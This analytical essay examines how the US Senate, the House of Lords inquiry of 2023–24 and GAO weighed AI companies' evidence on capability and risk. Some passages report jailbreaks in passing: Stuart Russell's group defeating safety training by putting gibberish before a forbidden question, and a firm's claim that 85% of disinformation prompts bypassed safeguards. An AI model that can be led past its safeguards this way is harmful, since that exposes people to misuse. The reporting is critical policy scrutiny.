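On 3 March 2026 a Senate Commerce subcommittee held a hearing called "Less Hype, More Help", where industry witnesses spoke about labour shortages and saving lives. Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) described the hearing as a deliberate move away from doomsday scenarios. If a committee labels forecasts of powerful AI as hype in a hearing's title, witnesses have little reason to bring evidence for or against them.

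### Counting industry's share

Two published counts exist for the American events. Leach categorized the 21 people who testified at the six Senate oversight hearings, then read 15 hours of testimony and grouped passages of about three lines by theme. Leach concluded that the participants "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry.

The numbers do not quite support that. Leach's text gives industry ten of 16 participants, but the table lists 21 names. Eight of these (38%) are labeled only as technology industry. Another three have a mixed label, including Marcus and the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio, and two more, including Saunders, used to work in industry. Counting all of them gives 13 of 21, or 62%, but that puts some of the companies' best-known critics on the companies' side. Industry's share was larger in the first three hearings, which dealt with general rules for AI.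 Five of the nine witnesses were serving executives, from OpenAI, IBM, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft.

Miller kept a running list of guests at the closed forums. Of the 108 guests at the first six, 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (including unions and think tanks), and 14 from universities. Industry's share was 41% across the six forums but about 60% at the first, the one most senators attended.

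On a narrow count, industry supplied about two-fifths of the people at the Lords inquiry, the Senate hearings and the Senate forums in each case. The three used different methods, and the counts use different categories, so the similar shares may be partly coincidence. The share of seats also seems a poor measure of influence, because an executive who spoke to 65 silent senators had a much better platform than one of the 17 guests at the eighth forum.

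Leach tried to trace influence more directly by comparing what industry witnesses claimed with what senators repeated. In the best example, Altman said that current systems could not yet help to cure cancer, but at the next hearing Blumenthal listed curing cancer among "enormously productive uses" without the caveat. He may well have believed that he was summarising the evidence.

Another of Leach's examples is weaker. Nvidia executive William Dally told senators that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and Leach presents Senator Cory Booker as using the same metaphor. But Booker used it at the first hearing, in May 2023, and Dally testified at the third, in September, so Booker cannot have taken it from Dally's testimony. Leach picked representative quotations and did not count how often each theme came up, so the analysis can show that senators and executives talked alike, but not who persuaded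 whom.

### Why hear industry at all?

The argument for giving companies a large share of the witness seats is that they know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't. Companies also disagree with one another, as Montgomery and Altman did, so a committee that hears several can check each company's claims against the others'. This works well on questions where their interests conflict, such as how to regulate models that anyone can download, but less well on the pace of progress, because most of them have the same reason to make it sound fast.

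Critics reply that company witnesses narrow what members think is possible. Leach points to Blumenthal, who told the second hearing that a pause in AI development was not going to happen. Leach blames the industry's story that AI is inevitable. But Bengio and Russell, who had signed a public letter asking for a pause, testified at the same hearing. Blumenthal had heard the case for a pause and rejected it, perhaps because he had absorbed the industry's view or because a pause looked politically hopeless in 2023. More critics on the panel might not have changed his mind.

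The argument for hearing companies because they have information justifies much less than committees usually grant. A committee that hears a company for its data needs the data itself and a witness who has seen it. Microsoft's and Meta's policy staff could tell the Lords what their companies wanted from regulation, but they were probably not the people to ask how the next model was performing in training. A chief executive can usefully make promises on the company's behalf, but his predicted date for AGI is an opinion. Committees could ask for the researcher who runs a company's capability tests, get the results in writing beforehand, and hear an independent evaluator such as METR in the same session.

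Former employees are a partial substitute, since they can speak without going through a press office. But their knowledge goes out of date quickly. Saunders, for example, could describe OpenAI only up to the day he resigned.

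## Weighing company evidence: the House of Lords inquiry of 2023–24

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard more witnesses from companies than from any other background, but testimony doesn't necessarily affect a report's findings. The committee numbered its report's paragraphs and footnoted its sources, so readers can trace findings to the people who supplied the evidence. Companies that develop LLMs supplied little of the evidence for the committee's forecasts of technical progress. They supplied much more of the evidence for its assessment of how dangerous the technology might be, which is also where it worried most about their motives.

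### Sources for the technical forecasts

| Finding | Main sources the committee cited |
|---|---|
| Compute used in training grew 55-million-fold in a decade | A government paper |
| It could grow by up to a millionfold in the next decade | Ian Hogarth |
| A leading model could cost $600 million to $3 billion within three years | Epoch |
| Open models are unlikely to outclass the best closed ones within three years | Royal Academy of Engineering, Stability AI, two technology magazines |
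| Unexpected leaps in problem-solving are a realistic possibility | Government Office for Science, two posts on an online forum about AI safety |
| Imminent, widespread unemployment is not plausible | Bodies for market researchers and creators, a university institute, Goldman Sachs |

The committee got its figures for both past and future compute from the government, the first from a paper by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the second from Hogarth, who ran a government taskforce. A 55-million-fold rise over ten years is almost sixfold a year, while a millionfold rise is about fourfold a year. Hogarth said "up to" a millionfold, so he was forecasting slower growth than in the previous decade, although his talk of breath-taking capabilities gave the opposite impression.

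The committee introduced these figures by stating that models will get "bigger and more capable". The figures support "bigger", but they support "more capable" only if extra compute reliably produces extra ability, and about a page later the committee wrote that there was no predictable relationship between improvements to inputs and problem-solving.

Epoch's cost forecast is easier to trust because Epoch does not sell language models. Epoch also gave figures for 2023, so readers can see how steep a rise it expected. It estimated that renting the compute to train a model might cost $40–100 million, and that building and maintaining the infrastructure might cost $300–600 million. The committee warned in footnotes that the rental figures were only indicative and that further infrastructure costs could be substantial.

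Stability AI is the only developer of large models in the table. It makes open models, so if it told the committee that open models would stay behind closed ones, it was speaking against its own interest and its evidence deserves more weight. But in the same sentence the committee also said that open models will suit users who do not need the most advanced abilities, and the company may have been the source for only that part.

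The large developers also appear elsewhere in the chapter, often describing faults in their own products. The committee cited Microsoft, Google, academics and the security firm NCC Group for a list of weaknesses that included bias, invented answers, leaks of private data and trouble with multi-step tasks. Zoubin Ghahramani of Google DeepMind told members that training models on machine-generated text could degrade the information environment. The committee was right to use this evidence, because companies have little reason to invent such statements and other witnesses backed up the list of weaknesses.

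In written evidence dated 5 December 2023, three months after the call for evidence closed, OpenAI (2024) answered four questions. One was how the next generation of models would develop over three years, and what would drive leaps in capability after that. OpenAI replied that future models, including near-future ones, would be "significantly more capable", more flexible and more accessible. It expected them to adapt to individual users and to handle speech and images as well as text. Although OpenAI was training some of the world's most advanced models, this was roughly what a regular ChatGPT user could have guessed. It gave no dates or measurements, and it did not discuss what would drive the later leaps.

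The committee's most enthusiastic claim did not come from the developers either. In the opening chapter of its report, the committee wrote that LLMs were "likely to introduce some epoch-defining changes", citing Hogarth, DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute. By the end of the next chapter, it had dropped "likely" and wrote, without a footnote or any new evidence, that LLMs "will have impacts comparable to the invention of the internet". The nearest thing to a source is a comparison by Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, but he was talking about how open-source software had helped young internet companies to compete.

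### "The majority of our evidence"

The committee wrote that "the majority of our evidence" suggested catastrophic events, meaning harm on the scale of 1,000 or more UK deaths, were less likely within three years but that nobody should rule them out. It did not publish a count. Many submissions came from copyright holders, who had no reason to discuss mass casualties, so the committee presumably meant a majority of those who had addressed the subject.

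In footnote 219, the committee cited two questions from an oral session and five written submissions. Three of the submissions came from AI developers: Microsoft, Google (jointly with Google DeepMind) and OpenAI. The other two came from the Royal Academy of Engineering and DSIT.

The committee cited OpenAI's submission for a judgement that the submission does not contain. The committee had asked how credible the likelihood of catastrophic risk was, and whether anyone had credible warning indicators for the next generation of models. OpenAI described its testing before releasing a model, its voluntary commitments of July 2023, an industry fund of $10 million for safety research, and a new team called Preparedness that would write a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities. It did not give a likelihood for a catastrophe within three years or any other period. The closest it came was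 to say that the risks increase in scale and severity as models advance, especially if a malicious person directs the model or if the model does not share human values.

That statement fits the other half of the committee's sentence, about not ruling catastrophe out, and the committee may have meant the footnote to cover both halves. If so, it had fewer sources for the reassuring half than a reader would assume. The footnote also misprints the submission's number as LLM0013 instead of LLM0113, so a reader who looks it up by number will not find OpenAI's evidence.

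The committee quoted nothing from the other four submissions on the likelihood of a catastrophe, so a reader cannot tell which of them gave an opinion about the three years and which only described the risks. Elsewhere in the report, Microsoft and Google warned of serious risks, mostly from other companies' products. Both said that powerful open models posed security risks serious enough to need more guardrails, and Google DeepMind added that nobody can reverse the spread of a capability once a model is openly available.

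The oral session also fits the footnote poorly. According to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), the transcript for 19 September, the two cited questions were whether LLMs posed a limited or an existential risk, and what other "piece of the puzzle" researchers would need for superintelligence. Neither the questions nor the answers mentioned a three-year period. Baroness Harding raised it in the next question, when she asked about risks that could emerge in one to three years. Chris Anley of NCC Group replied that his firm saw little or no direct evidence of AI in the cyber incidents it handled, and that AI had so far raised the overall risk by a small to moderate amount. Stuart Russell said that some American national security officials worried about terrorists using LLMs to develop biological weapons, and that his research group could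 get past a model's safety training by putting gibberish in front of a forbidden question. This exchange would have been a better source to cite, although nobody in it estimated the chance of a catastrophe either.

The committee had stronger support for a related finding, that LLMs would at first make existing crimes easier and cheaper rather than create new kinds of danger. For this it cited Ofcom, the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Open Data Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, a government assessment and three company witnesses. This evidence gives the three-year judgement some indirect support, because a sudden catastrophe is less likely if LLMs mostly help criminals commit the crimes they already commit. The support is limited because financial and communications regulators, though they know about fraud and disinformation in their own sectors,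 have no special knowledge of what an unreleased model will be able to do.

The committee's wording on catastrophes also became stronger, from "less likely" in the body of the report to "not likely" in its formal conclusion and executive summary. "Less likely" probably meant less likely than the everyday crimes the committee had just described, which is a much weaker claim than saying that catastrophes are unlikely.

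Company evidence was most useful when it identified gaps in knowledge. OpenAI admitted that scientific measurements of the risks from the most advanced models were "still nascent". Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, separately told members that there were no agreed warning indicators for catastrophic risks from AI, as there were for pandemics. The committee quoted both, called the gap an "intelligence blind spot" and asked the AI Safety Institute to fill it as an immediate priority. The committee was right to act on a company's admission after hearing the same point from an official with no product to sell. But the admission also weakens the committee's own forecast that a catastrophe is at least three years away, because the absence of warnings is poor evidence if nobody has warning indicators.

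### Existential risk

The committee was more confident about existential risk, a global threat to human life. It judged this almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to within ten. Just before this, it set out findings from some surveys and the views of Phil Blunsom, Stuart Russell, the Oxford Internet Institute and Owen Larter of Microsoft.

The committee quoted Blunsom, Cohere's chief scientist and also a professor at Oxford, as saying that he did "not see a strong existential risk from large language models". In the transcript, he went on to say that he meant a risk that would call for a national response on the level of nuclear proliferation or climate change, and that many experts would place the technologies differently. He was still sceptical, but he was ranking LLMs below nuclear weapons, whereas the shortened quotation reads like a judgement on whether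 the danger exists.

Russell broadly agreed about the models of 2023. He thought LLMs were not on the direct path to superintelligence but were part of what it would require. The biggest missing part was the ability to make long-term plans in the real world. AlphaGo, a program that beats the best human Go players, can plan 60 to 80 moves ahead. A robot that sends a command to its motors every thousandth of a second would cover less than a tenth of a second in that many steps. People get round this by deciding something general, such as to attend a committee meeting, and filling in the smaller steps later. Russell said researchers did not really know how to make machines do this, but many groups were working on the problem and making rapid progress.

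Russell then said that some of his colleagues thought people might have "as little as five years" to work out what to do. He called himself a little more conservative, but could not say with any certainty that it would take more than 20 years. The committee reported the 20-year figure but left out the five-year one and his remark about rapid progress. Five years from September 2023 falls well within the decade that the committee went on to call safe.

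The omission is less serious than it sounds, because the five-year figure was second-hand and was a deadline for deciding what to do, not a predicted date for disaster. Members could have asked which colleagues he meant and why they disagreed with him. They also missed that his main point could have given them one of the warning indicators they complained of lacking. One of the world's best-known AI researchers had just named an ability that would make AI much more dangerous, and the AI Safety Institute could have tested for it.

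Russell also described possible disasters that would not require superintelligence. Systems that talk to hundreds of millions of people might gradually make Western countries and China more hostile to each other until they fought a nuclear war without knowing why. The committee does not discuss this scenario in its section on existential risk. The current limits of LLMs' planning are a weaker argument against it than against scenarios that involve superintelligence.

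Only the surveys in the section give a date near the end of the committee's ten years. According to the committee, some surveys of "industry respondents" gave a 10% chance of human-level intelligence by 2035, while others found that people thought such developments unlikely and were not concerned. The committee took this from a DSIT discussion paper and did not name the surveys or say how many people answered them. If the 10% is right, the committee's conclusion follows fairly easily, since several more things would have to go wrong after human-level AI arrived to cause a catastrophe. But a 10% chance of human-level AI in about a decade also seems a good reason to plan for it, whereas the committee concluded that existential concerns must not distract ministers.

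The Oxford Internet Institute told the committee that current capabilities were "meaningfully different" from those an existential threat would require. Hardly anybody disputed that in 2023, but it doesn't show what the models of 2030 will be able to do. Larter, Microsoft's director of public policy, expected AI safety to mature in the coming years. He may have been right, but he was describing what his own industry hoped to do.

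The ten-year judgement is therefore much weaker than the three-year one. Apart from the surveys, nobody the committee cited for it had offered a probability, and the witness who discussed timescales most directly had declined to rule out success within 20 years. The committee's sources for the idea that existential risk was a distraction were one oral witness, Arnav Joshi, and submissions from the company Kairoi and from Andreessen Horowitz, an American venture capital firm which had an interest in seeing the subject dropped.

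### Who gains from a warning

The committee discussed company motives mostly in a chapter on open and closed models. It described two routes to regulatory capture. Companies may lobby, or officials who lack technical knowledge may come to depend on a small group of private experts.

The committee found many reasons for concern about industry influence. Big technology firms were reportedly paying the salaries of congressional staff who worked on AI policy in Washington. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had set up the Frontier Model Forum, while Meta and IBM were backing a rival AI Alliance that favoured openness. The committee also reported a concern that people narrowly focused on catastrophic risk were dominating the safety debate, and that these people had often developed the models themselves. On this view, companies such as OpenAI gain when governments fear powerful AI, because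 they can afford strict rules more easily than small competitors can.

This argument has some merit, but OpenAI's evidence fits it only partly. OpenAI wanted better tests so that officials could decide which systems should face "heightened safety obligations", and it welcomed the UK's AI Safety Institute. Obligations on the most capable systems would apply to OpenAI before almost any other company, but they would also apply to any company about to catch up with it. It is unclear from the submission which effect OpenAI had in mind, and its staff may simply have believed what they wrote.

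The people who warned the committee about capture had interests too. Andreessen Horowitz said that large AI businesses must not be able to use "speculative claims of AI risk" to set up a government-protected cartel. A venture capital firm profits when young companies grow, and new rules can stop them growing. It therefore gains when a committee concludes that extreme risks are speculative, just as an established developer may gain when a committee takes them seriously. The committee called Andreessen Horowitz "a venture capital firm" but did not explain what it stood to gain.

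OpenUK (2024), which the committee also cited on regulatory capture, described itself as "representing the business of Open Technology in the UK". Its members' businesses could suffer if rules favoured closed models. The Open Markets Institute, which warned about companies distracting policymakers with "far-off, improbable risks", campaigns against monopolies. Lawrence, who saw "a very serious danger of regulatory capture", has a less obvious interest. He holds a professorship named after DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but he was not repeating the company's view.

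In the chapters up to the end of the discussion of existential risk, the committee cited Andreessen Horowitz's evidence in eight footnotes and OpenAI's in four. It cited Andreessen Horowitz on subjects including regulatory capture, strategic competition with other states, market power and the cost of university research. Footnotes are a crude measure, since one well-placed quotation can matter more than seven passing references, but the committee did consider evidence from companies other than the closed developers.

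Stability AI got even more of what it asked for. Its representative, Ben Brooks, told members that earlier failures to protect competition had produced "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers". He asked the government to make open innovation and competition in AI "an explicit policy objective". The committee recommended that the government make market competition "an explicit policy objective", but dropped the word "open" and added that it did not want ministers to back open models at the expense of closed ones. The committee had independent grounds for this recommendation, because a competition regulator had also said publicly that a good market would need both kinds of model. Even so, it adopted most of a policy requested by a company with a direct interest.

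A committee can consider witnesses' motives when it weighs their evidence, as testimony from the September panel shows. Lyric Jain runs Logically, which sells services against disinformation. He told members that a campaign like Russia's effort to influence the 2016 American election, which had cost $10–20 million, would now cost about $1,000. He also said that 85% of the disinformation prompts his firm had tried got past the safeguards on leading models. The committee repeated both claims, but presented the $1,000 figure as Jain's own estimate, though he had attributed it to what "experts believe". He did not say how many prompts his firm had tried. Several officials shared his general worry, but nobody else vouched for his numbers, and alarming numbers were good for his business.

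Anley's firm sells cyber security, so he had a similar reason to sound alarming, but he told members that AI had so far made only a small to moderate difference. His evidence is therefore more persuasive than Jain's, but the committee used both without drawing that distinction.

At the start of its chapter on risk, the committee recognised in principle that some organisations might have reasons to emphasise risk and others to downplay it. The only source it cited for this was a newspaper article on how the emphasis on apocalyptic risk helps business. Its recommendations were sensible all the same. It wanted officials to measure how new policies affect competition, have outsiders challenge their plans, get more technical training, and publish proposed standards for consultation. It had asked the minister, Viscount Camrose, what his department was doing to prevent regulatory capture. He talked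 about removing barriers for smaller companies and did not suggest any stronger governance.

### Hogarth's investments

Hogarth was a technology entrepreneur and investor before he took charge of the taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute. The committee noted that he and his investment platform had invested extensively in businesses directly associated with the policy he would lead. In a footnote, it cited his website and a business directory's entry for Conjecture, a London company that works on AI safety. When DSIT announced his appointment, it said he would sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them, and that it was putting in place measures against each potential conflict from the start of his role.

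Members questioned Hogarth in public and spoke to DSIT's most senior official, Sarah Munby, in private. According to *Large language models*, UK Parliament's list of the inquiry's publications, Baroness Stowell, the chair, wrote to Munby on 22 September 2023. Munby replied on 19 October, and Stowell wrote again on 30 November. The committee was reassured that the government took the subject seriously, and said there was no suggestion of a link between Hogarth's investments, his appointment and the government's later shift towards safety.

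The committee's timeline supports this. The prime minister announced a summit on AI safety on 7 June 2023, and DSIT announced Hogarth's appointment on 18 June, so the shift towards safety had begun before he had the job. But when the committee questioned Viscount Camrose, Stowell suggested that the shift towards safety and risk had come once the taskforce was established, according to the UK Parliament transcript.

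The committee was concerned that DSIT had set no deadline for confirming that the measures were complete and had not published enough about what they were. It recommended more detail at the time of an appointment and a public statement within six months that all the measures were complete. Under that rule, the statement on Hogarth would have been due in December 2023, while the committee was still at work.

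The committee was more careful about Hogarth as an official than as a witness. It quoted his compute forecast with his job title but did not mention his investments until the next chapter. This hardly matters for the forecast, which was lower than the recent trend. Anyone could check that against DSIT's figures, so a reader need not rely on his honesty or judgement. But a reader would want to know what he had owned when weighing his opinion that the government should deal with national security first and only then think about the opportunities, because nobody can check that opinion against a trend.

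### Was the committee consistent?

The committee was suspicious of companies that warned of extreme risk. Yet three of the five submissions it cited for the judgement that catastrophe was less likely within three years came from such companies, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. These companies have an interest in persuading lawmakers that their current products will not cause a catastrophe. The committee did not mention this interest in its discussion of catastrophic risk. If a company's interest is a reason to doubt its warnings, the committee should have examined the interest behind its reassurances just as closely.

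The committee did not, however, give companies the benefit of the doubt in its recommendations. It called it naïve to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms, and it asked for mandatory safety tests on high-risk models. Such commitments were most of what OpenAI had offered when asked about catastrophe. The hearings may have encouraged the committee's position. When Stowell asked Microsoft and Meta whether they could recall a model that had proved unsafe, Rob Sherman of Meta began by saying it depended on the technology. PC Gamer called his answer "somewhat rambling" in *Microsoft and Meta bosses were asked outright by a UK government committee*. The committee also accepted one warning from the closed developers, that powerful open models could spread uncontrollably, because other people had raised it too.

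The committee went further on copyright and sided against the developers. OpenAI claimed it would be "impossible" to train leading models without copyrighted material. The committee wrote that some technology firms were using such material without permission and reaping vast rewards. It told the government to act without waiting for the courts. One likely reason the committee was more critical of the companies here than in its forecast for the next three years is that newspapers, picture agencies and writers had sent in detailed evidence against them. Nobody had the same incentive to dispute the forecast, so the companies' contribution to it went unchallenged.

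The best defence of the three-year judgement is that its footnote also cites the Royal Academy of Engineering and the government. Without the three developers' evidence, the committee could have reached the same view, with help from the regulators who thought LLMs would mainly assist existing crimes. If the companies' evidence did not change the result, their commercial interest did not bias it.

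This defence is fairly good, but the academy and DSIT were not fully independent. The academy sells no models, and its fellows are engineers from industry as well as universities. It also wanted the UK to develop LLMs quickly, and told the committee that the country would otherwise lose influence over international standards. DSIT was responsible for both promoting the AI industry and managing its dangers, so it had reasons to lean either way. In 2023 it was defending a costly new safety institute, so its officials had little to gain by calling catastrophe unlikely, which makes their agreement more convincing. But the committee itself had warned that officials lacked technical knowledge and were coming to rely on a narrow pool of private experts. If that was true, the department was partly repeating the industry's view.

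The government's published assessment of the security risks from generative AI also ran only to 2025, while the committee's three years ran to 2026 at the earliest. Somebody had to extend that assessment by a year or more, in a field where the committee thought sudden leaps in capability were a realistic possibility. The people with the best information about later models worked for the companies, and OpenAI, at least, had declined to give a likelihood.

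The ten-year judgement on existential risk holds up less well under the same test. Without Blunsom, Larter and the surveys of industry respondents, the committee would have been left with Russell, who thought the missing abilities might arrive within 20 years, and the Oxford Internet Institute, which had commented on current models. Blunsom, the institute and the committee's specialist adviser all worked at Oxford. Colleagues at one university are more likely than strangers to share assumptions, though this is not evidence of collusion. The committee called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" when it could have written that it had little evidence beyond the next few years. It relied more heavily on industry views for its conclusion about existential risk than for the one about catastrophe.

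Stowell (2024) wrote to the technology secretary on 2 May that she was pleased the government agreed with the committee's assessment of "the stakes, trends and overarching approach". The government was agreeing partly with its own evidence, because DSIT had supplied the compute figures, the report of the surveys and one of the five submissions on catastrophic risk.

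## Interviewing developers: the Government Accountability Office's assessments

GAO's analysts interview AI companies in private, whereas the Lords committee questioned them in public and used footnotes that let readers trace most findings to a named witness. GAO's reports on generative AI list the companies the analysts met but usually attribute a statement to "one developer" or "commercial developers", so a reader cannot tell whether it came from OpenAI or Nvidia. GAO's strict internal checks partly make up for this. GAO also says far less about the future than the Lords committee did.

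### How GAO turns a request into a report

In 2023 Senators Edward Markey and Gary Peters asked GAO for a detailed assessment of the potential harms of generative AI, including environmental harm, and of ways to reduce them, according to *Senator Markey Applauds GAO's Report on the Environmental Impacts* (2025), from Markey's office. By that account, they did not ask how capable the technology would become. GAO responded with a series of reports, and both of the 2024 reports name Markey and Peters as the requesters.

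GAO's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021) describes what happens after a request arrives. Staff discuss the scope with the members of Congress who asked, then read the existing literature and consult outside experts. They fill in a design matrix, a planning table that lists each research question, the evidence needed to answer it, and the source and limits of that evidence. Everyone on the project affirms that they are independent of its subject, and GAO employees certify this again every two weeks.

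GAO classes interviews as testimonial evidence. Analysts can arrange them quickly and ask follow-up questions, but GAO warns that a few extreme answers can skew a small set of interviews, and that analysts may be tempted to generalise from the people they happened to interview. It tells analysts to judge how objective, credible and reliable the testimony is, to seek people with different points of view, and to weigh what interested parties say so that nobody has undue influence. It does not say how much to discount a company's account of its own product, and a general rule may not be possible.

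When a draft is ready, an independent analyst traces every piece of information in it to a source. This check might have caught the Lords committee's footnote that cited OpenAI's submission for a judgement the submission does not contain. But outsiders could find that mistake only because the committee had published the submission. If a GAO analyst misunderstood an interview and the checker missed it, nobody outside GAO and the company would know.

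Outside experts then read the draft. For the October 2024 assessment, GAO reported that it had incorporated technical comments from selected experts. It did not name the experts or describe their objections.

Some assessments end with policy options. Staff first define an objective that does not favour one course of action, then describe several ways to pursue it, with the opportunities and drawbacks of each. GAO tells staff not to rank the options. The options are meant for policymakers in general, including industry as well as Congress. Neither of the 2024 assessments of generative AI includes policy options.

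### June 2024: what generative AI is

GAO prepared *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the first report in the series, from July 2023 to June 2024. Staff interviewed eight developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. GAO chose them from the leading companies that had made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 to manage the risks of AI. It also searched for government reports, conference papers and peer-reviewed work published since 2022. The report covers basic questions, such as what generative AI is, how the models work and which industries might use them.

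In describing its methods, GAO mentions interviews only with the eight developers. The report also cites unnamed experts, but GAO did not explain how many there were or how it found them. For a 2018 assessment of AI, GAO had convened a forum with people from universities, industry, government and nonprofit organisations. The narrower choice was reasonable for a primer on how the technology works, because few people knew more about that than the developers, but it would have been a poor way to judge how good the technology was.

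GAO mostly avoided that judgement. To describe present capability, it used public information to compile a table of 25 models from seven of the companies, showing whether each could turn text into images, audio into text and so on. The table doesn't show how well the models did these things, and GAO didn't test them. The table also doesn't mark Anthropic's Claude 3 or Google's Gemini as able to produce code, although a brief test would have shown that both could.

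GAO relied on its literature search for possible uses in software, business, education and health care, and wrote that it "did not independently confirm these capabilities" or assess how mature they were. It added one expert's comment that trained staff need to supervise many generative AI products. A member of Congress could learn from this part that people had proposed using AI to write clinical notes and manage investments, but not whether it could do either reliably.

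GAO came closest to judging the pace of progress when it discussed compute. It reported that training one large model could take tens of thousands of processors running for months and cost several hundred million dollars. It said companies might struggle to keep increasing compute at the current rate because of the expense, the limited supply of chips and the difficulty of coordinating so many processors. This concern was sensible, but GAO did not estimate when growth might slow or how much a slowdown would affect what models can do.

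### October 2024: what developers do about safety

For its second assessment, GAO drew on interviews with the same eight companies about their safety practices, the weaknesses of their models and their training data. It did the work between June and October 2024 but also used information from the project it began in 2023, so readers cannot tell whether a company's statement describes its practice in 2023 or a year later.

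GAO described benchmark tests, red teaming, monitoring after release and reviews by teams from several disciplines. It then wrote that "we did not evaluate the efficacy of these practices" and that their efficacy "may not be fully known". Most of the individual statements about them also carry some sign of where they came from:

| Wording | Example from the October 2024 assessment | Evidence behind it |
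|---|---|---|
| "State", "stated" or "told us" | Developers monitor how people use their models after release | The companies' own accounts |
| "Recognize" | Models are not fully reliable | Companies' admissions, which GAO evidently accepts |
| "According to an expert" | Developers may not use multi-disciplinary teams for every model | An unnamed outsider |
| No attribution | Developers are "taking measures to safeguard sensitive information" | Largely interviews with the companies |

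When GAO wrote that developers "state" something, it did not vouch for the claim, but when it wrote that they "recognize" their models' faults, it implied that the faults are real. This distinction is fair, since companies have an interest in exaggerating their precautions and little interest in inventing defects. GAO also provided independent evidence of the defects, citing experts who had found that attackers need no advanced programming skill to get around a model's safeguards, and a report on methods of attack by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

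The claims about precautions had much less support. Several developers told GAO that they test whether their models can replicate themselves without human help, or assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. These tests are probably the most useful evidence the eight companies have about dangerous future capabilities. GAO gave no results from them and did not record whether it had asked for any. It also wrote that reviews before release "may lead the developer to delay deployment", but gave no example of a delay.

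GAO left out its warning that it had not evaluated developers' practices from the parts most people will read, the first-page takeaways and the web summary. The takeaways refer to "the common practices developers use to facilitate responsible development", so a busy member of Congress could easily conclude that GAO had examined the companies' safety work and found it sound.

### How GAO handles what companies withhold

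When companies would not describe their training data in detail, GAO wrote that without more information about how developers select data to comply with their own privacy and safety policies, it could not evaluate whether the selection works. It also noted that developers regard the data as proprietary and had not disclosed how much of it is under copyright, and that one expert thought transparency had worsened over time. In effect, GAO treated the refusal as a finding, which is more useful to legislators than an estimate would have been because Congress can change disclosure rules.

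GAO's third assessment, published in April 2025, covered the environmental and human effects of generative AI. GAO reported that companies were generally not disclosing how much energy and water their generative AI uses. Most existing estimates covered only the energy used to train models, and few covered water use. One of GAO's policy options was to improve data collection, for example by encouraging developers to report their energy and water use. GAO warned that developers might not want to release information they consider proprietary, and that it might be hard to separate the energy used by generative AI from a data centre's other energy use.

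GAO listed only voluntary approaches for this option: policymakers could "encourage" companies to share data, and developers "could provide" it. GAO does not claim that its lists of options are complete. But it had spent two years meeting companies that declined to disclose information, so mandatory reporting was an obvious alternative to describe, along with its costs.

GAO's work is easier when it studies federal agencies, as two other reports show. In July 2025 it reported on how agencies use generative AI. It interviewed officials at two White House offices and used inventories from 11 agencies to count generative AI projects, which rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. The count shows that officials were trying the technology, not whether it worked, but it comes from records rather than from what people chose to mention in interviews. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement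 is repeating the same mistakes* (2026) describes an audit of how agencies buy AI, in which GAO recommended that four agencies collect lessons from past purchases. All four agreed. GAO has no comparable way to make a recommendation to OpenAI and get a formal reply.

GAO has become a little more direct about companies' motives. In its October 2024 assessment, GAO noted only that developers may not advertise their models' limitations when they release new versions. In a December 2025 note on the malicious use of generative AI, it wrote that developers' incentives are "primarily focused on improving performance" and not on security.

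### September 2025: a forecast without a name

GAO also publishes two-page notes on new technologies, called Science & Tech Spotlights, which it aims to finish in three months, according to its update on services to Congress (GAO, 2025). A Spotlight published on 10 September 2025 covers AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks by themselves. It states that it "is not an audit product" and that GAO may revise it as the science advances (*Science & Tech Spotlight*, 2025). GAO's chief scientist reviewed it.

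The note contains the series' most specific statements about capability. GAO wrote that current agents are "limited to specific purposes, such as software development and autonomous vehicles". It also reported that the best agent in one study could complete only about 30% of software development tasks by itself, and that "one organization" expected agents to make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028.

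GAO did not name the organisation behind the forecast, so readers cannot find out whether it sells AI agents, advises companies that buy them or studies them at a university. The answer would greatly affect how much to trust the forecast. The forecast is also hard to test, because nobody counts day-to-day work decisions and they differ in kind, from choosing which customer to email first to choosing whom to lay off. GAO weakened the forecast further by writing that agents "may" make at least this share.

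The 30% figure has similar gaps. GAO named neither the study nor the agent, and it did not say how long the tasks would take a person. A 30% result would be poor for five-minute jobs but remarkable for week-long projects. The note's only reference is an October 2024 paper by Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, and colleagues. GAO also slightly understated the importance of software development by calling it a "specific purpose". People who expect rapid progress often do so because they think AI will write the software for better AI, so this purpose matters most to them.

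GAO has sourced forecasts better elsewhere. In its April 2025 assessment, it cited the International Energy Agency's estimate that data centres used about 4% of American electricity in 2022 and could use 6% in 2026. Readers can check that forecast because it gives a quantity and a date, and they know who made it. The two-page note probably leaves its numbers unattributed because it had a shorter format and deadline. But members are more likely to read a two-page note in full than any other GAO product, so it is an unfortunate place for anonymous numbers.

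### Why no report gives a date for AGI

The two 2024 assessments and the note on agents do not mention AGI, and GAO's summaries of the April and July 2025 reports contain no forecast of it. GAO has not said why, but its documents suggest some reasons.

It seems that nobody asked GAO to forecast what AI will be able to do. Markey and Peters wanted to know about harms and remedies, and GAO designs its work around what the requesters want. Its assessments usually describe the state of a technology, weigh the benefits and problems of using it, or analyse policy options. A forecast could fit any of these, but GAO does not treat forecasting as a standard task.

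GAO also has a standard of proof, stating in each assessment that it must obtain "sufficient and appropriate evidence" for its findings. The best evidence about AI two years from now is how companies' unreleased models perform today, and companies that would not describe their training data to GAO were unlikely to volunteer that information. In April 2025 GAO wrote that it was difficult to make definitive statements even about the risks of generative AI, because the technology changes quickly and developers keep key technical information private.

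A further reason is that GAO doubts anyone can predict how these systems will behave. In its April 2025 report, quoted by MeriTalk, GAO warned that generative AI systems "largely remain 'black boxes'" and that people "can only mitigate problems as they arise". In June 2024 it also wrote that larger models may have "emergent" abilities, which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. If so, forecasters who extend trend lines will sometimes miss the most important changes.

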